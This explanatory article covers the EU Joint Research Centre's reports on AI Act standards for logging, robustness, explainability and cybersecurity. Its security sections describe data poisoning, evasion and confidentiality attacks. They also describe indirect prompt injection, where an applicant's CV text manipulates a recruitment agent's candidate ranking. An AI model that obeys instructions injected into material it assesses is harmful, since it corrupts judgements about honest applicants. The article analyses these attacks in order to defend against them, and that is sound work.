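# The European Commission's Joint Research Centre scientists on AI Act standards and trustworthy AI

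## The scientists and the legal role of harmonised standards

The EU AI Act is a 2024 regulation that governs artificial intelligence in the European Union according to the risk each system poses. It bans a few practices and places few or no obligations on most systems. Its most detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as CV-sorting software for recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring. The Act sets general requirements for these systems, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. Since 2020 a small group of scientists at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science and knowledge service, has studied whether the technology and the standards are adequate for that purpose.

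### The four scientists and their publications

The group's main authors are Ronan Hamon, Henrik Junklewitz, Josep Soler Garrido and Ignacio Sanchez, who also publishes as Jose Ignacio Sanchez Martin. Their publications list all four as JRC staff, with Sanchez in the cybersecurity unit at Ispra in northern Italy.

The Joint Research Centre scientists published their first report, *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), on 13 January 2020, fifteen months before the Commission proposed the Act. It gave policy makers a survey of the technical weaknesses of machine learning. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), published on 17 May 2023, compared the draft law's requirements with the standards then under consideration. *Cybersecurity of Artificial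 Intelligence in the AI Act* (Joint Research Centre, 2023) followed on 11 September and dealt with a single requirement, security against attack. In October 2024, two months after the Act entered into force, the short brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, 2024) set out what the finished standards should look like.

| Publication | From the group of four | Other JRC authors | Authors from outside the JRC |
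|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and explainability report, January 2020 | Hamon, Junklewitz, Sanchez | none | none |
| Gap analysis, May 2023 | Soler Garrido, Junklewitz, Hamon | Fano Yela, Panigutti | Evas, André, Scalzo |
| Cybersecurity report, September 2023 | Junklewitz, Hamon, Soler Garrido, Sanchez | none | André, Evas |
| Standards brief, October 2024 | Soler Garrido, Sanchez | de Nigris, Bassani | Evas, André, Boulangé |

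### From an article of the Act to a test

Since 1985, EU product legislation has set only "essential requirements", and European standards have filled in the technical detail. The AI Act's essential requirements cover risk management (Article 9), data (Article 10), technical documentation (Article 11), record-keeping (Article 12), transparency (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Article 17 applies to the provider (the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name) rather than the product, and requires it to run a quality management system.

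Article 12, for example, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically as it runs, so that people can later trace situations that created a risk and monitor the system after its sale. A developer of CV-sorting software can learn from the article what the logs are for, but not which events to record, in how much detail, or what an inspector would accept as enough.

In a formal decision called a standardisation request, the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the missing detail, and they may decline. The version now in force, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025, reference C(2025) 3871), is addressed to two bodies, CEN and CENELEC. It covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and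 conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system before it goes on sale). Technical documentation has no standard of its own, and CEN and CENELEC must cover it in the others.

On logging itself the request is brief. It asks for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 12 and adds nothing more specific. The general conditions matter more, because they apply to every standard:

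- A harmonised standard must include, where applicable, methods of testing and criteria that somebody can verify objectively.
- It must reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research.
- It must carry an annex, Annex Z, that links each clause to the legal requirement it serves and identifies any relevant requirement the standard leaves uncovered.

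CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, join through their national standards bodies and work by consensus. The national bodies also run the public consultations on drafts, as the secretariat explains in JTC 21's *Standards in support of AI Act*. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not vote or draft text.

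For logging, this work has produced CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard that went out for comment in May 2026. The draft turns Article 12 into engineering requirements for identifying which events to log, continually reassessing that choice, and storing and protecting the records. It groups events by purpose: analysing hazardous situations, detecting a substantial modification of the system, monitoring the system after sale, and helping the customer supervise it. It also sets extra rules for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, including rules on the reference database and the people who review a match.

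No general standard can list every event that every product should log. The Joint Research Centre's 2024 brief made this point and proposed a minimum set of data (timestamps, software versions, user actions and decisions), along with clear rules for writing, implementing and testing a logging plan. For example, the developer of the CV-sorting software might find in its risk assessment that the software could mark down qualified applicants who have had career breaks. Its logging plan would then cover the time, the model version, the score and whether a recruiter overruled it, for each application. A tester would pick some rejected applications, and the company would pass the test if the logs were enough to reconstruct what happened to each one.

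The developer would need more than the draft itself, which relies on three other documents covering risk management, quality management and the international approach to AI logging. In June 2026, Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither the European nor the international logging standard was final.

Once CEN and CENELEC have finished a standard, the Commission assesses whether it satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover and meets the conditions of the request. How far this duty reaches has been disputed. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, relied on the ruling in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, arguing that a few large companies dominate the drafting of the AI standards and that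 the public cannot see whom the experts work for. Replying to the Ombudsman's inquiry of September 2025, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and is responsible for the final check, but maintained that it has no power to interfere with technical content if the procedure was lawful and the content matches the Act.

If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a step lawyers call citation. A system that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the Commission, the burden of proof then moves to the public authorities, who must show that the system does not comply. A standard that CEN and CENELEC have published but the Commission has not cited may be useful engineering advice, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

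The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a company that follows a cited logging standard is not presumed to meet Article 10's requirements for the quality of training data. Authorities can also rebut the presumption. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a cited standard, the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Companies are not legally required to use the standards. André, one of the scientists' regular co-authors, describes them as "one way to comply" in the slide presentation *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*. A company may design its own logging method and argue directly from Article 12 that the method is sufficient, but it then has to do so without the presumption of conformity, which could be expensive for a small firm. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) presents the standards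 as an accessible option that reduces legal uncertainty. Companies therefore have good reason to want the standards before their obligations begin.

### The calendar in December 2026

The standards have not arrived in time. The Commission first requested them on 22 May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that covered the same ten areas, matched the final law and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. The two bodies missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one of the requested standards, on quality management.

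Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, responded by moving the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. There are now two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses that Annex III of the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The original date was 2 August 2026.
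- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The original date was 2 August 2027.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both. In the recitals, the legislators give the late standards as one reason for the change, alongside missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first of the new dates. If much of the drafting is unfinished then, the Commission will presumably have to extend the request or issue another.

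### How independent the analyses are

In the abstract of the May 2023 gap analysis, Soler Garrido and colleagues call their work "independent expert-based analysis". The claim is fair with respect to the standards bodies, because the scientists had no product to sell and were assessing documents that other people had written. But they were not completely independent of those bodies, since JRC staff followed JTC 21's work as institutional stakeholders and helped the Commission monitor it.

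The claim is much weaker with respect to the Commission. The co-authors from outside the JRC are officials of DG CONNECT, the department responsible for the Act. Antoine-Alexandre André co-wrote three of the four publications, and André's slides list a post in DG CONNECT's unit A.2, which now supervises the Act's implementation. The 2020 report is the only one written entirely by JRC scientists. The timing also suggests closeness, since the gap analysis appeared five days before the Commission adopted its first standardisation request.

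Hamon and colleagues published in 2020 under a notice that the scientific output "does not imply a policy position" of the Commission, and the 2024 brief states that its views are purely those of its authors. Such notices keep the Commission from being bound by what its staff write, but they do not show how far the scientists stood from the people who drafted the law.

Co-authorship of this kind helps because much of the Act's wording is open, and officials who worked on the text know what a phrase was meant to do. The September 2023 report, for example, is based on the reading that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to the model inside it. Engineers working alone could have read the article either way, and which products can comply depends on the answer. However, an official's account of the intention is not binding, and only the Court of Justice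 can give the final interpretation.

A gap analysis holds the law fixed and measures the standards against it, so every mismatch counts as a shortcoming of the standards. That is a sensible method for helping standards writers, but it leaves little room to consider whether an article of the Act is too vague to test or asks for something no standard could deliver. Scientists who share responsibility for the article are also not the most likely people to raise that possibility.

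There is some evidence that the officials did not simply steer the results. André and Tatjana Evas co-signed the September 2023 report, which concluded that some high-risk systems built on emerging techniques may be unable to meet the cybersecurity requirement at all. This finding was inconvenient for the department in charge of the Act, although it attributes the difficulty to immature technology rather than the drafting of the law. The four scientists also published *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations* (Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues, 2024) in *IEEE Access* without policy officials as co-authors.

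The scientists and the Commission should not, however, be treated as fully independent sources. The 2024 brief argued that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations and not the rights of individuals. Eight months later, the Commission's new request barred CEN and CENELEC from basing harmonised standards on international ones unless these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. These matching positions come from the same institution and partly from the same circle of people. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from DG CONNECT and the JRC also reviewed all the draft standards together, and the Commission intends to rely on in-house expertise when it decides which ones to cite. The 2024 brief is therefore probably a good guide to what the Commission will accept, but a poor substitute for outside scrutiny of the Commission's approach.

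## Robustness and explainability in the 2020 report

In 2020, Hamon and colleagues surveyed the literature on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. They ran no experiments. Most of their report covers explainability and robustness. A system is explainable to the degree that people can get understandable reasons for its outputs. It is robust if it keeps working properly under errors, faults or unusual conditions, and the report extends this to deliberate attacks.

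Much of the interest in explanations came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that has applied since 2018. It gives people safeguards against decisions made by a computer alone, including the right to human intervention and to contest the outcome. These safeguards are of little use without explanations, because a reviewer has to follow the computation to usefully overrule it, and people need to know why they were refused something to contest the refusal. The scientists also saw explanation as an engineering tool, since understanding how a system works is a common way to find out where it will fail.

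### Transparency and two routes to an explanation

Hamon and colleagues distinguish three levels of transparency. The first, implementation, means an outsider knows how the model turns an input into an output, including its coefficients and thresholds. Most open-source models reach this level. The second, specifications, means the outsider knows enough about the task, training data, training procedure and measured performance to rebuild the model from scratch. Research papers usually supply part of this information. The third, interpretability, means understanding the model's underlying mechanism and the reasons for an output. AI systems generally did not offer this in 2020.

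A system can have one of these levels without the others, although the word "levels" suggests that each builds on the one before. For example, anybody can download the parameters of an open model whose maker keeps the training data secret, and a person can follow a ten-line scoring rule without knowing how its author arrived at it. The definition of interpretability also combines understanding an algorithm with showing that it agrees with human values such as fairness, but someone can understand a rule completely and still find it unfair.

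Developers can make a model understandable by design or explain it afterwards. They can build a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. Or they can train an opaque model, typically a neural network with a very large number of parameters, then give it chosen inputs and study the outputs. Many of these "post-hoc" methods use the outputs to train a second, simpler model that imitates the first. People use the simpler model as the explanation, so its accuracy depends on how closely it matches the original.

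A readable model avoids this problem but may be less accurate. According to the 2020 report, complex models usually give the best results on the hardest tasks, though a simple model with well-chosen inputs can sometimes match them.

### What the scholarship example explains

One example in the report is a university that awards scholarships automatically, using last year's marks and the academic standard of the applicant's class. The system turns a student down and lists three changes, any one of which would have been enough:

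- an average over all subjects above 14 (the student has 12.6);
- a mathematics mark above 11 (the student has 12) together with a class average in physics below 11 (it is 13);
- a physics mark above the average physics mark (the student has 11, against 12.6).

Researchers call these counterfactual explanations. If *f* is the model and *x* is the student's record, then *f*(*x*) = refuse. A counterfactual is another record *x′*, ideally as close to *x* as possible, for which *f*(*x′*) = award. The explanation is the difference between the two records.

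The student learns from the first condition that the model's answer would have been yes with an average above 14. The student can check the 12.6 against a transcript and work out how large an error in the marks they would have to prove on appeal. But the student does not learn why the threshold is 14, or whether students above it do any better at university.

The first condition also makes the decision look less close than it was. With ten equally weighted subjects, raising the average from 12.6 to 14 takes 14 extra marks in total. Under the third condition, slightly more than 1.6 extra marks in physics would have been enough. A university that showed the student only the first condition would mislead the student, even though the condition is true. Which counterfactual counts as "closest" depends on how the designer of the explanation measures distance.

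The figures in the other two conditions do not fit together. The second puts the class average in physics at 13, while the third puts the average physics mark at 12.6, which is also the student's own average over all subjects. The third may refer to a wider group than the class, or the scientists may have copied the wrong number. The mathematics requirement is odd too, because the student already meets it, so under that condition only the classmates' high physics marks prevent the award. The student can't change those marks but might well want to contest their effect on the decision, since the student's own marks would have won the award in a weaker class.

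### Why an explanation cannot guarantee causation

Later in the report, Hamon and colleagues claim that a sound explanation "guarantees" that the correlations a model has found are causal and not spurious. The scholarship example counts against this claim. The statement about 14 describes the model, so it is correct even if the model has learned a coincidence rather than a cause of academic success.

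The report's computer vision example supports the claim better but still does not establish it. A post-hoc method highlights the part of a photograph that led a model to answer "squirrel", and the highlighted area contains the animal's head. If the method had highlighted a bird feeder, the developer would have discovered a spurious correlation. The head is reassuring, but the model might be reacting to a patch of fur that many other animals share. An explanation can therefore expose a bad correlation without proving that the remaining ones are good. Establishing a cause requires an experiment or knowledge from outside the model.

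The claim also conflicts with the scientists' warning, eleven pages earlier, that most explanation methods are themselves statistical and can be wrong. It would be true by definition if an explanation counted as "sound" only when the correlations are causal, but that would not help an auditor, who would still have to find out which explanations are sound. In the abstract they supplied for the JRC's catalogue, Hamon and colleagues go further and present explainability by design as a guarantee of respect for fundamental rights.

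All three scientists later contributed to a more cautious statement. In *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (2023), a report on a March 2022 expert workshop, Kriston, Hamon and colleagues conclude that explanations *may help* to check whether a vehicle passed a difficult test because it recognised the situation rather than because of an artificial change in the test conditions. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues warn in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* that some explanation methods oversimplify or give inconsistent interpretations.

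### Two signs of unreliability, and how to test for them

In the 2020 report, a model is unreliable if it performs poorly in conditions that people would consider normal. It is also unreliable if it performs well but has a vulnerability that makes it malfunction in particular circumstances, whether these arise by chance or an attacker creates them.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to separate poor performance from a vulnerability. The software of an automated car classified a pedestrian by turns as a vehicle and as an unknown object, then as a bicycle 2.5 seconds before the impact. The operator took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The failure is poor performance by the standard of a human driver, who would consider a jaywalker normal, but it looks more like a vulnerability given that the system's designers had not planned for jaywalkers. Which label fits depends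 on what the developers counted as normal when they chose their tests.

Much of the advice on testing concerns the choice of test data. Hamon and colleagues recommend data from a different time and place than the training data, with ambiguous cases as well as obvious ones. Developers can also degrade the data on purpose. To create the ImageNet-C dataset, researchers added artificial snow, fog, blur and sensor noise to ordinary photographs so that developers could measure how much accuracy a model loses.

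Testing cannot settle every decision. For example, software that looks for tumours in medical images computes a probability, and the developer must choose the threshold above which it reports a tumour. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer tumours but raises more false alarms. Deciding how many false alarms are acceptable for each tumour found requires medical and ethical judgement.

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically what testing can only check on a sample of inputs. For a given input *x*, the goal is to prove that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* within a small distance ε of *x*, so that no slight alteration changes the output. Efficient algorithms exist for linear models, but neural networks are highly non-linear, and according to the report, the techniques could not yet handle large ones.

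That verdict applies to the tools of 2020 and can't be used to judge those of 2026. The report also describes a limit that does not depend on computing power, which is that such a proof covers only inputs close to ones already available. Proving that a malware detector never lets a malicious file through would first require a formal definition of a malicious file, and the scientists point out that none exists.

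The report's general remarks about AI have dated more. It says researchers agreed that human-level intelligence was unlikely in the coming decades, but no such agreement exists in December 2026. Its concern about reliability has lasted better. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) still describes altered inputs as a difficult challenge, such as when a hospital upgrades its X-ray machine and so changes the images that a model receives. In the July 2026 amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, the legislators list unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and lack of transparency among the risks inherent to AI systems.

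### The recommendations and the final Act

Hamon and colleagues made four recommendations, and the Act contains something similar to each. The resemblance is not evidence that the report influenced the Act, because the scientists relied on the 2019 ethics guidelines of an expert group that the Commission had appointed, and Nolte and colleagues regard the same guidelines as the conceptual basis of the Act.

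The first recommendation was an impact assessment for AI, modelled on the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, which requires an organisation to examine the risks to people before it processes their data. The scientists wanted one for any automated system that could harm people's interests or rights, including autonomous machines that move through public space. Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) introduced a fundamental rights impact assessment that complements the GDPR one. Its scope is much narrower than the scientists wanted, covering only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private operator of delivery robots would not have to carry one out.

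The 2020 report's second proposal was for standard robustness tests, which would establish the range of data and conditions in which a model works. The Act contains no such test. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks. According to Nolte and colleagues, this division first appeared in the Commission's 2021 proposal; earlier policy documents, like the 2020 report, had treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. They also note that the Act defines neither robustness nor "consistent" performance, and that it regulates whole systems while researchers mostly test models. Anyone who writes a standard test first has to define these terms and decide whether to test the model or the whole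 system.

Third, the scientists wanted published good practice on known vulnerabilities, including a catalogue of attacks and remedies like the one the American organisation MITRE keeps for conventional computer systems. They thought many machine learning developers, who tend to come from statistics, knew little about standard security procedures. Article 15 names the main types of attack and obliges providers to address them where appropriate, but does not set up a catalogue. But the Commission must issue guidelines on applying the article, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a robustness guideline that includes advice on systems that continue to learn.

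The fourth recommendation, explainability by design, has the loosest counterpart in the AI Act, and scientists who made it in 2020 later concluded that the Act does not require it. Under Articles 13 and 14, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) and its human overseers must be able to interpret the outputs. In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), including all four JRC scientists, argued that this does not create a duty to use explanation techniques, which have technical limitations. On their reading, the Act relies on documentation and human oversight and does not ban black-box models.

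They were analysing the proposal, however, and the final Act adds Article 86, which allows people affected by certain high-risk decisions to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require any particular technique, so the 2023 reading still holds, but a bank that cannot find out what led to a refusal will struggle to comply. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the new right will probably add little, partly because the EU's Court of Justice has read the GDPR's rules on automated decisions broadly.

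It is uncertain whether the student in the scholarship example could use Article 86, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes university admission and essential public benefits but does not mention scholarships. If the article did apply, the statement about 14 would cover one element of the decision but not the role the system played, for example whether an official had looked at the file.

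Hamon and colleagues also asked, but did not answer, whether certificates should expire for systems that keep learning from new data, since such systems can behave very differently after a few updates. Under the Act, certificates expire after at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for the uses in Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page. The provider can have them extended after a reassessment, and the issuing body can withdraw them if the system no longer complies.

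These limits are the same for a system that never changes and one that updates every night. Under Article 43, changes from continued learning do not require a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance at the first one. How well the provider predicts these changes therefore matters more than the certificate's expiry date. In most Annex III areas, including recruitment, providers assess their own systems, so there is no certificate to expire.

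### What the 2024 brief asks of robustness standards

The October 2024 brief leaves it to the standards to define how developers should determine the "appropriate" level of robustness that the Act requires. As with logging, the Joint Research Centre scientists do not expect an exhaustive list of techniques, or one way of measuring robustness for every system. International standards have begun to cover techniques for some types of AI, and European standards can build on them. The scientists mainly ask for a core of horizontal requirements, which apply to all kinds of high-risk system. These requirements should give developers criteria and priorities for choosing robustness measures, and define the technical conditions for measuring, monitoring and reporting the results.

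For software that reads X-rays, a standard of this kind would require the developer to derive a metric from the intended use and its risks, such as missed fractures, and to state which machines and hospitals the tests covered. It would not set a maximum error rate, and the developer would still choose the metric and the pass mark. Whether two assessors would reach the same verdict on the same software depends on how precisely the standard's criteria are worded, and the brief contains no sample wording.

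## Securing an AI system when its model cannot be fully secured

Article 15's duty to withstand deliberate attacks is difficult for providers, because no known technique makes a machine learning model fully resistant to attack. The Joint Research Centre scientists proposed four principles for dealing with this problem in their September 2023 report on cybersecurity. First, the legal duty applies to the AI system and not directly to the model inside it. Second, the provider must carry out a security risk assessment that takes the system's design into account. Third, proven cybersecurity practices and AI-specific controls must work together for as long as the system is in use. Fourth, the available techniques for securing models have limits.

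Those limits show up in several kinds of attack. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something wrong. In evasion, an attacker gives a trained model an input designed to make it err. In a confidentiality attack, an attacker extracts secret information, such as the training data or the model itself. Ordinary security measures like access control can keep attackers away from a model, but they don't remove the weakness, which usually comes from how the model learned rather than from a patchable programming error.

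### Why a weak model need not make a weak system

The scientists' central argument runs as follows:

1. The law requires the system to be secure, and a model is only a component of a system.
2. A weakness in the model matters to the extent that the system lets an attacker reach it and lets the result do harm.
3. Controls outside the model can reduce both. They can restrict who sends inputs, what the software accepts, what an output can trigger and who checks it.
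4. So a system with an imperfect model can comply, provided that these controls bring the risk down far enough.

The risk from an attack is roughly *r* × *v* × *h*, where *r* is the probability that an attacker gets a malicious input to the model, *v* is the probability that the model then fails, and *h* is the harm that follows. Researchers who harden models try to reduce *v*. Even if their best method leaves *v* at one half, a company that cuts *r* from one in ten to one in a thousand lowers the risk a hundredfold without changing the model. Real attackers adapt, so none of these numbers stays fixed. Securing the system around a vulnerable model should fail when *r* is close to one and the company cannot reduce *h* without stopping the system from doing its job.

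The argument applies better to evasion than to data poisoning. An evasion attack must pass through the finished system, where the provider can add safeguards. Poisoning happens earlier, and filtering inputs helps little if the model was already flawed when the provider received it. The provider then depends on checking its suppliers, testing the model and limiting what its outputs can do.

### Legal risk and security risk

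The provider assesses risk on two levels. Under Article 9, it examines the harm that the whole system could do to health, safety or fundamental rights, whatever the cause. In a narrower, more technical security assessment, it goes through the system's components to determine what an attacker could reach, how, and with what effect. It then uses the results in the Article 9 assessment.

A system can therefore be high-risk under the Act but carry little security risk. The Act classes exam-scoring software as high-risk because a wrong mark can damage a student's education, whether or not anyone attacks the software. If the software runs on one offline computer in an examination office, few people could attack it, and the provider may need only modest security measures. The Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight, still apply in full.

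This flexibility is sensible, but it relies heavily on the provider's own judgement. Providers that assess their own systems save money if they find the security risk to be low.

### An easy case and a hard one

In the scientists' easy case, trained staff run the tool locally and no attacker controls its inputs. Here *r* is close to zero, and it hardly matters that a clever input could fool the model, because no attacker can supply one. This holds as long as the provider also knows where the model came from, since a company that downloads a model from a public website has not controlled its training.

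An assistant that reads strangers' text and can act on it is much harder to secure. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. Such an agent is high-risk under Annex III. Every applicant writes text for the model to read, so *r* is practically one for any applicant who wants to manipulate the model. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when a model treats text in a document as an instruction rather than as material to assess.

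Nannini and colleagues argue that ordinary software outside the generative model should enforce the limits on an agent's privileges, so that the model cannot bypass them. The company might let the assistant draft emails but not send them, and open the files for one vacancy but no others. Even if manipulated, the model could not then leak the personnel database or reject four hundred people overnight.

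But the company wants the assistant to rank candidates, and a manipulated CV that rises to the top of the list pushes an honest applicant down. Restricting the assistant's privileges does not prevent this, because the assistant needs permission to rank candidates. A recruiter who reread every CV would catch the manipulation, but the assistant would then save very little work. Filtering the text and checking a sample of rankings would lower the risk, but the company would have to measure by how much. The argument therefore works well for harmful actions but much less well for corrupted judgements.

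The Joint Research Centre scientists accepted that some high-risk systems built on emerging technologies may not be able to comply using existing measures, including outside controls. The recruitment assistant may be one of them. Nannini and colleagues conclude, on different grounds, that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

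### Whether the reading survives in the final law

The 2023 report analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, which legislators later changed. However, the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15 still applies to "high-risk AI systems" and still requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so the scientists' reading of what must be secure remains valid.

The paragraph has nonetheless become more demanding. The proposal required resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance, and the final version adds attempts to alter its outputs. It also adds confidentiality attacks and model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) to the list of attacks. The proposal called for measures to prevent and control attacks, and the final version also calls for measures to detect, respond to and resolve them, where appropriate. Given that list, a provider that took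 no measures at the level of the model would at least have to explain why they were not appropriate in its case. Adding outputs also makes the requirement harder for the recruitment assistant to meet, since a candidate's changed rank is an altered output even if the assistant does nothing else wrong.

Article 55 is a larger change, because the 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. It covers models with systemic risk, which are those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations or designated by the Commission. Their makers must carry out adversarial testing and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (2026) summarises this duty as preventing unauthorised access, manipulation or compromise. The 2023 statement that the Act focuses on AI systems is therefore now incomplete.

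It remains a correct account of Article 15. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulatory objects, with the model's maker responsible for one and the agent's provider for the other. Article 55 is of limited help to the provider of the recruitment assistant, because protecting a model against theft does not stop a CV from misleading it, and the adversarial testing is meant to find systemic risks, not unfair shortlists. If the provider builds on a smaller model, Article 55 does not apply.

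The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 security law for hardware and software products, supports the scientists' approach. It too applies to whole products, including the cloud functions they depend on, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Before the law was formally adopted, BSI, the British standards body, expected compliance with it to count as evidence of meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. Article 12 of the final law allows this only if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity also demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. A company that has secured its servers and update process but has not considered poisoned data does not qualify. Article 12 does not extend this treatment to the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements.

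### Objections from the machine learning literature

In 2025, Nolte, Rateike and Finck compared Articles 15 and 55 with machine learning research and observed that the Act regulates systems, while researchers mostly test models. This is a problem for the JRC scientists' argument. A provider can find published figures for how often an attack fools an image classifier, but will have more difficulty finding out how much safer an input filter and a human check make the classifier. Without that measurement, the claim that outside controls have reduced the risk far enough is the provider's opinion.

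The scientists could reasonably reply that testers can attack the whole product instead of the model alone, as security firms do with ordinary software. But the result depends on the testers' skill and time, and one team's failure to break in does not show that nobody can.

They had in any case conceded part of the point themselves. In *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations*, Hamon and colleagues found gaps in the current ways of assessing whether AI systems are secure, and no established security practices tailored to AI. They named three challenges:

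- AI technologies are diverse and complex, so a control that suits one may be useless for another.
- Assessors have to judge risks that are specific to AI.
- Developers have to design AI systems to be secure from the start, when much of the existing advice is about defending a model that somebody has already trained.

All three make it harder to show that a given set of controls outside the model is enough. The 2024 paper calls for further research, which makes the system-level argument look less settled as a route to compliance than it did in 2023.

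Nolte and colleagues also understand both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions of performance. If they are right, containing the damage meets only part of the duty, because an attacker who changes a system's outputs has disrupted its performance, even if a person later limits the consequences.

The scientists have a good answer to this in the wording of Article 15, which refers to measures to respond to and resolve attacks. Those measures would be pointless if the law treated every successful attack as a breach, so the legislators must have expected some attacks to succeed. The answer is convincing when somebody notices the attack and corrects the output in time. It is weaker for the recruitment assistant, because an applicant who loses an interview to a manipulated CV will probably never find out.

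### The security standards, from 2023 to December 2026

A provider that wants to combine proven practice with AI-specific controls needs standards for both. In a 2023 review, the scientists found that the ISO/IEC 27000 family covered ordinary software and information security, but that committees were still writing the standards for attacks on AI. The conventional standards were also biased towards organisations' objectives, a problem the 2024 brief criticised in international standards generally.

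ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, the main international standard on AI security, on 14 October 2026, after a committee had worked on it since 2022. For each threat, it has about a page on the attack, its possible consequences and ways to detect and mitigate it, according to ISO27001security, a website about this family of standards. Its stated aim is to give organisations information, so it is useful to engineers but gives assessors little to test a product against.

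ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, had been quicker, publishing EN 304 223 on 15 January 2026. The standard sets out 13 principles and requirements covering the whole life of an AI system. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, the threats it addresses include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. But EN 304 223 is not one of the standards the Commission requested for the AI Act, so following it brings no presumption of conformity.

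CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft standard from JTC 21 that went out for comment on 7 May 2026, is meant to provide this. It follows the final Article 15 closely. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It also requires testing, including adversarial tests with stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, and "red-team" exercises in which testers play the attacker. Like the 2023 report, it treats security assessment as a contribution to the overall risk management process rather than a separate system.

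The draft's principles adopt much of the scientists' position, accepting that nobody can eliminate every security risk. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation. This is close to the argument about outside controls, but it omits the scientists' warning that some systems may be unable to comply. If a good enough justification can always replace a missing technique, it is hard to see which system would fail. That depends on the acceptance criteria for tests, which the draft covers in less than a page.

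Three other features of the draft are likely to cause difficulty:

- Conventional security is outside its scope. A provider must take that part from elsewhere, and the presumption of conformity would presumably not extend to it. The Cyber Resilience Act standards may eventually help, but the European Commission announced the first of these only in November 2026, with more than 30 still to come.
- One note to the definition of cybersecurity risk, which draws on the ISO/IEC 27000 family, speaks of harm "to an organization". The introduction does mention health, safety and fundamental rights, but an assessor who relied on the note could overlook the applicant or the patient.
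- Threats to generative AI get about a page. According to Nannini and colleagues, recent classifications of attacks on agents came too late for the working documents of January 2026.

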